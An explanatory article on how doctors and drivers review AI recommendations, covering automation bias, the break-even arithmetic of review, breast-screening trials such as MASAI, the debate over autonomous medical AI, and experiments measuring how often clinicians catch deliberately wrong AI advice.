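# How doctors and drivers review AI recommendations before acting on them

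## What it means to review an AI diagnosis or route

In review before action, a person accepts, changes or rejects an AI recommendation before anyone acts on it. The reviewer may be a doctor looking at a computer's reading of a scan, a flight dispatcher (who plans an airline's flights from the ground), a courier with a computed order of stops, or a driver whose phone suggests a faster route. In medicine, the usual name is "clinician in the loop" or "human in the loop". The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before use, according to BMJ Future Health's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026). Drivers review recommendations less formally. When the navigation app Waze suggests a different route mid-trip, the driver taps "Change route" to follow it or "No thanks"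 to stay on the current one, according to Waze's *View alternative routes*.

Doctors and drivers review AI recommendations to stop wrong ones before they do harm. But the review can become a formality that would let nearly any recommendation through.

### A scan and a detour

In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists independently read four X-ray images of each woman. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) follows about 462,000 women through this programme. The study's 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use an AI tool called Vara MG. A radiologist using the tool reads the images first. If the radiologist finds nothing suspicious but the software has scored the images as highly suspicious, an alert marks the suspect region, and the radiologist looks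 again and accepts or rejects the alert.

The driver's case is from Denver, where a crash backed up traffic on the road to the airport on a Sunday in June 2019. Connie Monsees, who was on her way to pick up her husband, opened Google Maps. It offered her a detour that would take 23 minutes instead of 43, she told CNN in an interview that Gizmodo quoted, and she took the exit.

Both reviewers now needed their own evidence to check the recommendation against. The radiologist had the images and a first judgement made before seeing the AI's answer. That judgement was not fully independent, because the software had already tagged the examinations it considered normal in the radiologist's worklist, so a missing tag was a small hint. Monsees could see stationary traffic and, once off the highway, other cars going the same way, which reassured her. But Google Maps had suggested the detour to many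 of those drivers too, so the other cars were much weaker evidence for the route than they seemed to someone driving among them.

The reviewer then makes a comparison. A radiologist can look at the marked region and judge whether the tissue there justifies the mark. Monsees could compare 23 with 43, but both numbers came from the app.

A reviewer can do more than accept or reject a recommendation. A doctor may order a different test from the one proposed, and a driver may follow half of a detour and then leave it. The German alert, however, allowed only acceptance or rejection. It appeared in 2,233 examinations, and radiologists accepted it in 1,077 of them.

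Drivers act on an accepted recommendation much sooner than doctors do. When a radiologist accepts an alert, the woman's images go to a consensus conference, where at least the two readers and a head radiologist decide whether to call her back for more tests. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Drivers acted on a route almost as soon as they accepted it, and no colleague reviewed the decision first.

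Last, the reviewer may or may not learn the result. Monsees learned it on the same trip. *Cars Get Stuck in Mud After Following Google Maps Detour* (McCluskey, 2019) reports that rain had turned the detour's dirt road to mud and that nearly 100 cars got stuck. WUNC's *Google Maps Leads About 100 Drivers Into A 'Muddy Mess' In Colorado* (2019) describes them as gridlocked in a field. Eisemann and colleagues expected to need two to three years of follow-up to tell which of the radiologists' 1,156 alert rejections were sound and which had missed a cancer. Part of the answer comes from interval cancers, which *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, or within two years after the last one.

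Keeping these steps apart matters because an error or a benefit can disappear between them. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics where a language model advised clinicians. Reviewers later judged its advice actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 encounters, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. But a subsequent trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and no serious adverse event that the investigators attributed to the tool. The notes show what clinicians let through, not whether patients were injured. A correct recommendation can also do damage if, for example, it sends more patients to a clinic than the clinic can see.

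### What the tools compute, and what they miss

An image classifier turns a picture into a number. Vara MG consists of neural networks (layered statistical models) that its makers trained on more than two million mammography images, with labels from radiologists' reports, annotations and biopsies. It gives each examination a score between 0 and 1, where 1 is the most suspicious. The developers set two cut-offs so that, on average, the software tags about 60% of examinations as normal and raises an alert for the most suspicious 1.5%. The rest get no label. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that a different tool, used in a large Swedish trial, scored examinations from 1 to 10, and only those scoring 10 went to two radiologists. That tool also highlighted suspicious findings on the image, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial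 shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate*.

Either way, the score is based on images. Vara MG uses a woman's earlier mammograms where they exist, but not her family history or a lump she has noticed since. The score reflects the model's confidence in its reading, not the chance that the woman has cancer.

Given a description of a patient and a request for possible diagnoses, a language model writes a list, usually with the most likely first. It does this by predicting which words should follow the description, based on the text it was trained on. An article in BMJ Future Health notes that on some complex reasoning tasks, such systems outperform doctors who have access to the same systems, but that these tasks don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice. The model has only the information somebody typed. If the doctor did not examine the abdomen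 or left the finding out, the model will rank the diagnoses without that finding and may present them just as confidently.

A route planner, in its textbook form, treats the map as a network of road segments. Each segment e has a predicted cost c(e), most often the minutes needed to drive it at a given hour, and the planner looks for the route P with the smallest total:

C(P) = Σ c(e), summed over every segment e in P.

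Cost can include tolls, fuel or lateness at a delivery, but anything left out of c(e) has no effect on the route. Fortune's *Navigation apps lead to string of crashes* (2018) reports residents' complaints that shortcut routes were bringing traffic and crashes to Baxter Street in Los Angeles, which is one of the steepest streets in the area and has a blocked view at the top. The complaints give only the residents' side, but they show how a street can be quick and still be a bad choice in other ways. The planner may also lack information about why a driver chose a road. Android Central's opinion piece *Is anyone else sick of this unreliable Google Maps tool?* complains of automatic rerouting away from roads that people had picked for their charging stations or because a large vehicle could use them.

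Google's *How we're reimagining Maps with Gemini* describes a new version of Maps that tells drivers the trade-offs of alternate routes, such as a faster trip with a toll, and uses more than 10 million driver contributions a day to warn of crashes and roadworks. Such reports help most on roads that somebody has already driven that day, so they can't warn the first driver on a wet dirt road about the mud.

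### Two ways a review fails

A reviewer can accept a wrong recommendation or reject a right one. Two rates describe how often. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects or corrects, and the false override rate is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Neither is the same as the override rate, the share of all recommendations, right or wrong, that the reviewer does not follow. If w is the share of recommendations that are wrong, then

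override rate = w × catch rate + (1 − w) × false override rate.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A careful reviewer rejects 30 of those 50 and 95 of the 950 correct ones. Another reviewer rejects every eighth recommendation without looking. Both override 12.5% of the recommendations, but the careful reviewer catches 60% of the errors and the other catches about 12%.

The German figures have this problem. Radiologists rejected about 52% of the alerts they saw, so they were clearly not accepting them automatically, but without the outcomes nobody can say how many rejections were right. The "normal" tags give some indication of how much work it takes to catch errors. In the AI group, 8,032 examinations tagged normal still went to a consensus conference because at least one reader (not always one using the tool) saw something suspicious, and those conferences led to 20 cancer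 diagnoses. Measurements of how often doctors catch AI errors come from experiments in which the researchers know the right answer.

In *Understanding the AI Wave*, a brief for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), Biro and Salvador (2025) describe a change in the clinician's job. A clinician who used to produce a diagnosis or a draft now judges one that a machine has produced, and is the final check on it. The brief, which presents their own views and not necessarily AHRQ's, lists four habits of mind that can lead a trained person to accept a wrong answer.

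Automation bias means giving an automated recommendation more weight than the evidence for it deserves. Time pressure and heavy workload make it worse, and hospitals often buy AI tools to relieve both. Complacency means checking a system less closely because it is usually right. Confirmation bias is a preference for information that agrees with what one already believes, so doctors check an output less carefully when it matches what they suspect. Functional fixedness means that a plausible answer on the screen makes it harder to think of a less obvious one.

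Automation bias and complacency overlap, and writers define them differently. Roughly, automation bias concerns how much weight the reviewer gives a recommendation, and complacency concerns how carefully the reviewer checks it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 paper, says complacency is worst among people who use a generally reliable system, are doing several tasks at once and are near the end of a shift. Confirmation bias can lead reviewers to trust the AI too much or too little. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, points out that clinicians may dismiss the AI's conclusion when it disagrees with their first assessment.

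Reviewers can also be misled when a machine flags nothing. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, uses a definition of automation bias from Mosier and colleagues that covers both commission errors, where people follow a wrong directive, and omission errors, where they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that the bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. Radiologists in the German study spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged "normal", against 30 seconds on those with no label. Much of that gap may be sensible, as normal images are easier to read. But Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may use automation bias to reduce needless recalls, while the alert limits that bias by appearing only after the radiologist's own reading.

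News reports don't show which habit was involved in Denver. Monsees was hoping for a detour when she opened the app, and the app had one, which at least resembles confirmation bias.

The AHRQ brief argues that clinicians who trust a tool too much save the most time but catch the fewest mistakes, while those who re-examine every output may lose the benefit altogether. Long use can also erode the ability to check, which is called deskilling. Biro and Salvador give the example of a radiologist who gradually loses proficiency at reading images unaided. They also mention the generation effect, in which people remember better what they have worked out or written themselves, so a doctor who only approves notes may recall less about the patient.

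### Four conditions for oversight

In 2026 Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argued in *npj Digital Medicine* that involving a clinician does not by itself make oversight meaningful. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises their four conditions: the clinician must know the system, have enough time to weigh its output, have the authority to dispute its advice, and be able in practice to intervene. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, calls these epistemic capacity, cognitive space, decisional authority and intervention effectiveness.

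**Knowledge.** The German radiologists received training in what the tool's tags and alerts meant before they used it. They needed to keep that knowledge current because the product went through ten updates during the study and the underlying AI models changed three times. The AHRQ brief suggests that clinicians ask how accurate a tool is documented to be, which patients it has been validated on, and when it is less reliable, but it acknowledges that many clinicians get minimal explanation. As far as the reports show, Monsees had only a travel time, which doesn't indicate whether the planner accounted for the road surface.

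The radiologists took a median of 99 seconds to read examinations that set off the alert, more than three times as long as for unlabelled ones. Their work allowed them to slow down, whereas a driver has to decide before reaching the exit. But W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that clinicians often lack the knowledge and time to review AI, and that policymakers should rely on them less. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), published in The Regulatory Review, summarises his article.

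**Authority.** Both reviewers could say no. The driver's authority was in fact the more complete, since she answered to nobody. In the German programme a radiologist who accepts an alert must still persuade a conference, whereas a rejection goes no further unless the other reader has raised a suspicion. The procedure therefore checks a mistaken yes more thoroughly than a mistaken no. (The law on who answers for the decision is a separate matter.)

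**Practical ability to intervene.** The radiologist decides before anybody recalls or treats the woman, so rejecting the AI's recommendation changes what happens next. Monsees could also have rejected the route at the exit. Soon afterwards, with mud underneath and other cars around, recognising the error was no longer enough to correct it.

The Denver case fully meets the condition of authority but meets the others poorly or only for a few moments, so a "No thanks" button alone does very little to ensure review.

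It is less clear that the four conditions are sufficient. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives an earlier list: causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to knowledge, self-control, and fitting intentions. Causal power largely overlaps with authority and the ability to intervene. Intentions are the interesting addition, because a reviewer could have knowledge, time, authority and a working override and still mainly want to finish the worklist. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, also requires that the clinician can inspect the underlying clinical information and can continue safely when the system is unavailable. Inspection seems to matter most in the two cases here. The radiologist could look at the breast tissue itself, but Monsees could not see the road until she was on it. More time at the exit would not have helped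 her much without another source of information about the road ahead.

### Doctor, dispatcher, courier and driver

Reviewers' circumstances differ enough that a procedure that suits one may be useless to another. The table shows the typical circumstances of each kind of reviewer, though individual jobs vary.

| | Doctor reading a scan | Flight dispatcher | Courier | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
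| **Time available** | Seconds to minutes; longer if colleagues confer | Minutes to hours before departure | Minutes before the round, seconds at each stop | Seconds before a turn |
| **Independent evidence** | The images, earlier scans, the patient's history | Weather, airspace notices, condition of the aircraft | Knowledge of streets, parking and customers | The road in view, signs, local knowledge |
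| **Reversibility** | High before treatment; a missed disease may progress | High before take-off; fuel limits changes in flight | High for stop order; a missed delivery slot is gone | Usually high at the next junction, sometimes nil |
| **Record kept** | Signed report; sometimes the AI's output too | Flight plan and release | Location trace and delivery scans | Perhaps a location trace; seldom any reasons |
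| **Feedback received** | Days to years; sometimes none | Within hours, when the flight ends | The same day | Within minutes, for the chosen road only |

The driver's quick feedback is less useful than it appears because it covers only the route taken. A driver who refuses a good detour arrives late without finding out that the other road was clear. Radiologists also get little feedback on the alerts they reject. A later cancer diagnosis may show that an alert was right, but only if someone connects the diagnosis with the old scan.

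## Choosing which recommendations a person should review

A hospital that installs a diagnostic tool has to decide which of the tool's outputs a doctor will review before anyone acts on them. Reviewers reject some correct recommendations along with the wrong ones, so if the tool is accurate enough, reviewing every output will introduce more errors than it corrects.

### The break-even error rate

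Let e be the AI's error rate (the share of its recommendations that are wrong), d the reviewer's catch rate, f the false override rate, and r the chance that a reviewer who catches an error replaces it with the right answer. When a radiologist rejects a false "cancer" result, the only other answer is "no cancer", so r is 1. When a doctor rejects a wrong diagnosis or a driver refuses a bad detour, r is lower because the replacement may also be wrong.

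The reviewer puts right a share dr of the wrong recommendations, which leaves e(1 − dr). The reviewer also rejects a share f of the correct ones, and the simplest assumption is that each of those rejections ends in an error. Together,

final error rate = e(1 − dr) + (1 − e)f.

With nobody reviewing, the error rate would be e. Review therefore lowers it only if

edr > (1 − e)f,

which means that the reviewer corrects more errors than he or she creates.

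Suppose a reviewer catches 50% of the tool's errors (d), finds the right answer for 80% of those (r), and wrongly rejects 2% of correct recommendations (f). If the tool is wrong 10% of the time, 1,000 recommendations contain 100 errors. The reviewer corrects 40 of them but makes 18 of the 900 correct ones wrong, which leaves 78 errors and lowers the error rate to 7.8%. If the tool is wrong only 2% of the time, the same reviewer corrects 8 of 20 errors but makes about 20 of the 980 correct ones wrong, which raises the error rate to 3.16%. Review reduces errors only when the tool's error rate, e, is above f/(dr + f), which is about 4.8% here.

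The reviewer is just as good at the job with the second tool, but there are fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations to reject by mistake. Catching more errors helps only up to a point. A reviewer who corrected every error but rejected 2% of correct recommendations would still introduce more errors than they fixed if the tool's error rate were below about 2%. For a very accurate tool, reducing needless rejections matters more than catching more errors.

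The assumption about rejections is harsh. A driver who rejects the best route for one that takes a minute longer loses very little, and a later step, such as a consensus conference, may reverse a radiologist's mistaken rejection. In such cases, f should count only rejections that lead to a bad result.

### Unequal harms and rare errors

A missed cancer and a needless recall do different amounts of harm. If leaving a wrong recommendation in place does harm H and wrongly changing a correct one does harm K, review reduces harm only if edrH > (1 − e)fK.

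Radiologists seem to treat a miss as about twice as bad as a false alarm. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, estimated this ratio from radiologists' decisions on chest X-rays. If a tool reports "no disease", an error left in place is a miss and a wrong rejection is a false alarm, so K is half of H and the break-even error rate in the example drops from 4.8% to 2.4%. If the tool reports "disease", K is twice H and the break-even rate rises to 9.1%. A hospital might sensibly review only a tool's negative results, or only its positive ones, depending on how often each kind is wrong.

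On the road, the harms can differ more in size. The detour near Denver airport promised to save 20 minutes, so a driver who wrongly refused one like it would lose about that much time. If getting stuck in mud delays a driver by five hours, review with the same reviewer would be worthwhile even if only one detour in 300 ended in mud. But that result assumes drivers can recognise half of the bad detours before taking them. If they have no information about the road surface, d is close to zero, and their review isn't worthwhile at any error rate.

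So far, d has stayed the same while e changed, but in practice d may fall as errors become rare, partly because of complacency. Even an attentive reviewer has reason to become more lenient. A reviewer who knows that a tool is wrong one time in ten starts with odds of 1 to 9 that a recommendation is wrong. If the tool is wrong one time in 50, the odds are 1 to 49, and the reviewer needs evidence more than five times as strong to be equally suspicious. A more lenient reviewer will miss more errors but also reject fewer correct recommendations, so f should fall too. The errors that remain after the software improves may also be the ambiguous cases that people find hard.

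These reasons suggest that the catch rate, d, will fall, but a hospital would have to measure d and f in service to know. The effect could be large. Suppose a software update halves the error rate from 10% to 5%, but the catch rate drops from 50% to 25% while f stays at 2%. The final error rate with review is then 5.9%, compared with 5% for the new version without review.

### Everything, some cases or none

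An average error rate hides differences between cases. If the AI's score shows which recommendations are more likely to be wrong, a hospital can group recommendations by score and apply the break-even test to each group.

Take a tool that is wrong in 40 of 1,000 cases. It marks 200 cases as uncertain, and 32 of the errors are among them. The other 800 cases contain only 8. With the reviewer from the earlier example, the three possible arrangements give these results:

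| What the person reviews | Cases reviewed | Errors left per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 43 |
| Only the cases marked uncertain | 200 | 31 |
| Nothing | 0 | 40 |

Reviewing every recommendation gives the worst results of the three approaches, even though it takes five times as much work as reviewing only the uncertain cases. All of the gain comes from using the score to choose which cases to review, so it shrinks if the score doesn't separate wrong recommendations from correct ones well.

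Sorting also can't find errors that come from missing information, such as the mud on the Denver detour. A route planner could still prompt drivers to confirm routes for other reasons, such as an unpaved road, where a mistake would be serious even if unlikely.

In breast screening, researchers have tested having no radiologist, or one instead of two, read the mammograms that software scores as low risk. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging*, a narrative review, describes a study by Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues in which software ruled out mammograms with a low probability of cancer before any radiologist saw them. With a cautious threshold, this reduced the reading work by 17% but also excluded 1% of the examinations with cancer. Balta and colleagues had one radiologist instead of two read mammograms with scores of 1 to 7. This reduced the work by 32.6%, and the programme would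 still have caught every cancer that screening had found.

### One reader or two: the Swedish trial

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a similar arrangement on a much larger scale. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to either AI-supported screening or standard reading by two radiologists without AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) write in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that, to their knowledge, this was the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening.

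In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. For the 1% with the highest risk, the readers were instructed to recall the woman by default, unless the finding was obviously a false positive. The software failed for 342 women, whose images went through standard reading.

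Hernström and colleagues reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. Gommers and colleagues later reported the interval cancers, the trial's main outcome, after at least two years of follow-up.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Women analysed** | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| **Readings by radiologists** | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| **Women recalled** | 1,110 | 1,027 |
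| **Cancers found at screening** | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| **Interval cancers** | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| **Sensitivity** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Specificity** | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group. The false-positive rate was almost the same in both groups, and the AI group's slightly higher recall rate could have been due to chance.

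The trial showed non-inferiority on interval cancers, which is a weaker result than a reduction. Before it began, the researchers decided to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above that of double reading. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so AI-supported reading met this criterion, but the interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI support prevents interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI support, 82 against 93, but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, notes that this difference was not significant.

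The difference in sensitivity was significant but needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found (338 of 420 in the AI group), so it rises when screening finds more cancers, even if some of them would never have caused illness. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next round, and some may have been harmless. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers (those that have not spread into surrounding tissue), which is evidence against the second possibility. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have done harm.

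At least one radiologist read every examination in MASAI, and the software determined whether a second one did too. A single reader could recall a woman whose score was 1. The trial therefore supports dropping the second reader for most women, but it didn't test having no reader at all. The software both sorted the examinations and marked suspicious areas for the readers, so the results don't show how much each function contributed. The 16 radiologists were mostly experienced, and 11 read more than 5,000 examinations a year. AJMC (2026) quotes a Lancet news release in which Jessie Gommers, the lead author of the final analysis, said that the results potentially justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have already started to do so.

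AI can also increase the number of cases that people review. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's results, and the AI acted as an independent third reader. If the AI's score passed a set threshold, the examination went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This protects against radiologists missing a cancer, but two radiologists still have to read every examination.

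### Handing the case over instead of reviewing it

Agarwal and colleagues tested the more radical idea of giving each case to either the AI or a radiologist, and seldom to both. They asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients, with or without the AI's predictions and with or without clinical history. Five experienced chest radiologists provided the reference answers. The AI alone matched these answers better than 78% of the participants did, but seeing its predictions did not improve the participants' accuracy on average.

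The researchers then calculated the best way to use the AI's prediction to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with AI. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and tried a range of dollar costs for a missed diagnosis. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, the best policy was to give nearly every case to the AI when a miss cost less than $100. When a miss was expensive enough, radiologists handled 51% of the cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. The policy with the fewest costly errors also saved $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient compared with having them read every case without AI.

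The AI did best on its own when it gave a very low probability of disease, and radiologists did better than the AI when its prediction was uncertain. Showing them an uncertain prediction made their decisions worse. They gave the prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, and treated it as independent evidence even though both were based largely on the same X-ray. A radiologist who combined the two correctly would have benefited much more from the AI, and the calculated policy would have sent many more cases to radiologists who could see its prediction. The advice to have either the AI or a radiologist decide each case, rather than both together, therefore depends on how radiologists currently use predictions, and training might change that.

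Agarwal and colleagues first circulated the paper in July 2023, revised it in November 2025 and issued another version in August 2026. That version still recommends assigning most cases to either a radiologist or the AI, but lists several limits. The researchers did the calculation for one finding at a time, and they measured accuracy by agreement with experts, not by confirmed disease. They also leave open whether the result applies to generative AI. Radiologists were more accurate when they had the clinical history, which the AI never saw, so a hospital that gave cases to the AI alone would lose any accuracy the history could have added.

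MASAI's results can be consistent with this. Its single readers did well using the AI's score, but the trial compared them with pairs of unaided radiologists and had no group that relied on the AI alone. Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the chest X-ray experiment, has since argued for separate roles for AI and radiologists. In the Radiological Society of North America's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, he also said "We're not there yet" about general systems that could handle a senior resident's range of tasks.

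### An eye test without a reviewer

An authorised test for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can make people with diabetes lose their sight, already gives results without a specialist checking them. Sánchez describes the main trial, which included 900 people with diabetes. The system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, and met the trial's preset targets for the US Food and Drug Administration.

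The error rate that matters for review depends on both these figures and how common the disease is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people tested have it. The test finds about 87 of them and misses 13, and it clears about 816 of the 900 healthy people and wrongly flags 84. So about 1.5% of the negative results are wrong, compared with nearly half of the positive ones. Someone with a positive result would normally see an eye specialist, who can correct a false alarm, so in effect a person reviews only the group of results with the higher error rate.

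Having the reviewer from the earlier examples check the negative results would do more harm than good, even if a miss counts as twice as bad as a false alarm. The same test could need more supervision in a clinic where 30% of patients have the disease, because about 5.7% of its negative results would be wrong, which is above the break-even point.

### The argument for AI alone

Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla want autonomous AI to do much more than a single eye test. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, they argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines and managing chronic diseases. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves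 and doctors lose skills by relying on it. Once AI is consistently better than doctors, they argue, a doctor who tries to correct its errors is likely to make the results worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some medical work by 2030.

The break-even argument can be applied to most of a doctor's thinking, and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises the evidence. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that people and AI models working together improved results when the people were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better. Reluctance to accept algorithmic advice appeared in 75% of the studies on the subject and was strongest among experts, which suggests a high f. Deskilling would lower d. The authors make an exception for radiology, where they think AI and doctors still work best together because AI alone has not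 reliably beaten radiologists.

But AI can outperform doctors and still benefit from their review. In the first example, the reviewer cut the error rate from 10% to 7.8%. The reviewer didn't need to be more accurate than the tool when working alone, only to recognise some of its errors without rejecting too many correct answers. The chest X-ray experiment supports this, even though it found no average benefit from AI assistance. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that an ideal combination of the radiologist's judgement and the AI's would score 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. The radiologists had useful information to add but didn't combine it well with the AI's. The case for using AI alone therefore depends on how doctors review now, and a better way of reviewing could weaken it.

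Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine whose book Emanuel and Baker-Butler criticise in JAMA, accepts that doctors may sometimes get in the way when the AI has a curated set of facts. He doubts that it would get those facts from patients, who often don't know which details matter. He cites an Oxford study in which AI was much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described the case than when it received a clinical summary. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) that the laypeople were describing somebody else's symptoms, so the study didn't test a patient talking to an AI. They point to 461 real visits in which an AI questioned patients online before they saw a doctor. The AI's treatment recommendations were better than the doctors', even though the doctors could see the AI's recommendations.

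That study is stronger evidence than a written test case, but it covered a small part of medicine. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses what appears to be the same study and notes that it covered mainly simple respiratory and urinary complaints in virtual urgent care. The judges knew which recommendations came from the AI. In 21% of cases, the AI's confidence was too low for it to make a recommendation. Somebody has to treat those patients, so the study better supports having AI handle some cases and doctors the rest than having no doctors.

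In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects that most of the evidence measures steps in care, such as choosing the right test, rather than whether patients get better. He cites the Kenyan trial, where AI advice improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. This is a good reason not to infer better health from better test scores. It is weaker evidence against AI acting alone, because clinicians in that trial decided what to do with the advice, and Emanuel could equally take the result as a sign that they used it poorly. Ranji wants studies of real patients that compare AI alone, clinicians alone, and clinicians who use AI, and that measure safety and unintended harm as well as health.

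John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to be in the loop because care involves people. He also objects that many of the studies were simulations without blinding, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*. Emanuel answers that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that the prediction concerns the next four years. His answer is partly fair, since newer models may well be able to do more than older ones suggest. But faster progress on simulated cases would not remove Whyte's objection to simulations.

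Two of the four JAMA authors have a financial interest in the answer. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online clinic that treats patients with AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. TecnoAndroid reports that Curai still keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases.

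## How often doctors catch a wrong AI diagnosis

Researchers measure how many AI errors doctors catch by choosing cases with known answers and giving doctors wrong advice on some of them. In these experiments, doctors still got the right answer in about a fifth to more than half of the cases where the advice was wrong.

### Wrong suggestions on scans

Dratsch and colleagues published the best-known experiment in 2023, and the AI in it did not exist. Twenty-seven radiologists each read 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested category on the BI-RADS scale, which radiologists use to grade how suspicious a mammogram looks, and the radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

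| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column slightly understates the catch rate, because a radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion but chose another wrong category counts as a failure. Correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the left-hand column, so the gap between the columns does not measure the harm done by wrong advice. To separate the help from the harm, the researchers would have needed unaided readings of the same mammograms.

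Sánchez warns against applying these figures to routine screening. Systems in clinical use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and no patient's care depended on these readings. Radiologists who had just agreed with the ten correct suggestions at the start also had some reason to think the product was seldom wrong, so part of what looks like automation bias was a sensible inference from a misleading sample. But a more realistic error rate would not necessarily improve the catch rate, because reviewers who rarely see errors have less reason to suspect one.

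In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans, once with AI marks and once without. Some marks falsely flagged harmless variations in the arteries. Inexperienced readers rated the affected scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false marks. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Each group had only three readers, so the differences between groups are rough estimates.

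An AI can also mislead doctors by failing to mark a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cases where the AI had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but the comparison with unaided readings makes it fairly clear that the AI caused the drop. A hospital that measured only how its radiologists respond to alerts would not notice these errors, because they occur when the AI gives no alert.

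### Wrong advice from a language model

A radiologist can check a false mark on an image by looking at the marked spot, but a doctor who gets a diagnosis with reasons from a language model may have to work through the whole case again to find a mistake.

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and the usual reference sources. For a random half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group each doctor was in scored the list of diagnoses,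 the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Doctors given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free ones. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors given the flawed recommendations also put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

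Both groups had AI advice, and the control group's advice contained no errors. The trial therefore measures how much lower doctors score with flawed advice than with correct advice. It doesn't show whether using ChatGPT makes doctors better or worse, since no group worked without it. The doctors who received flawed advice might have scored even lower on their own.

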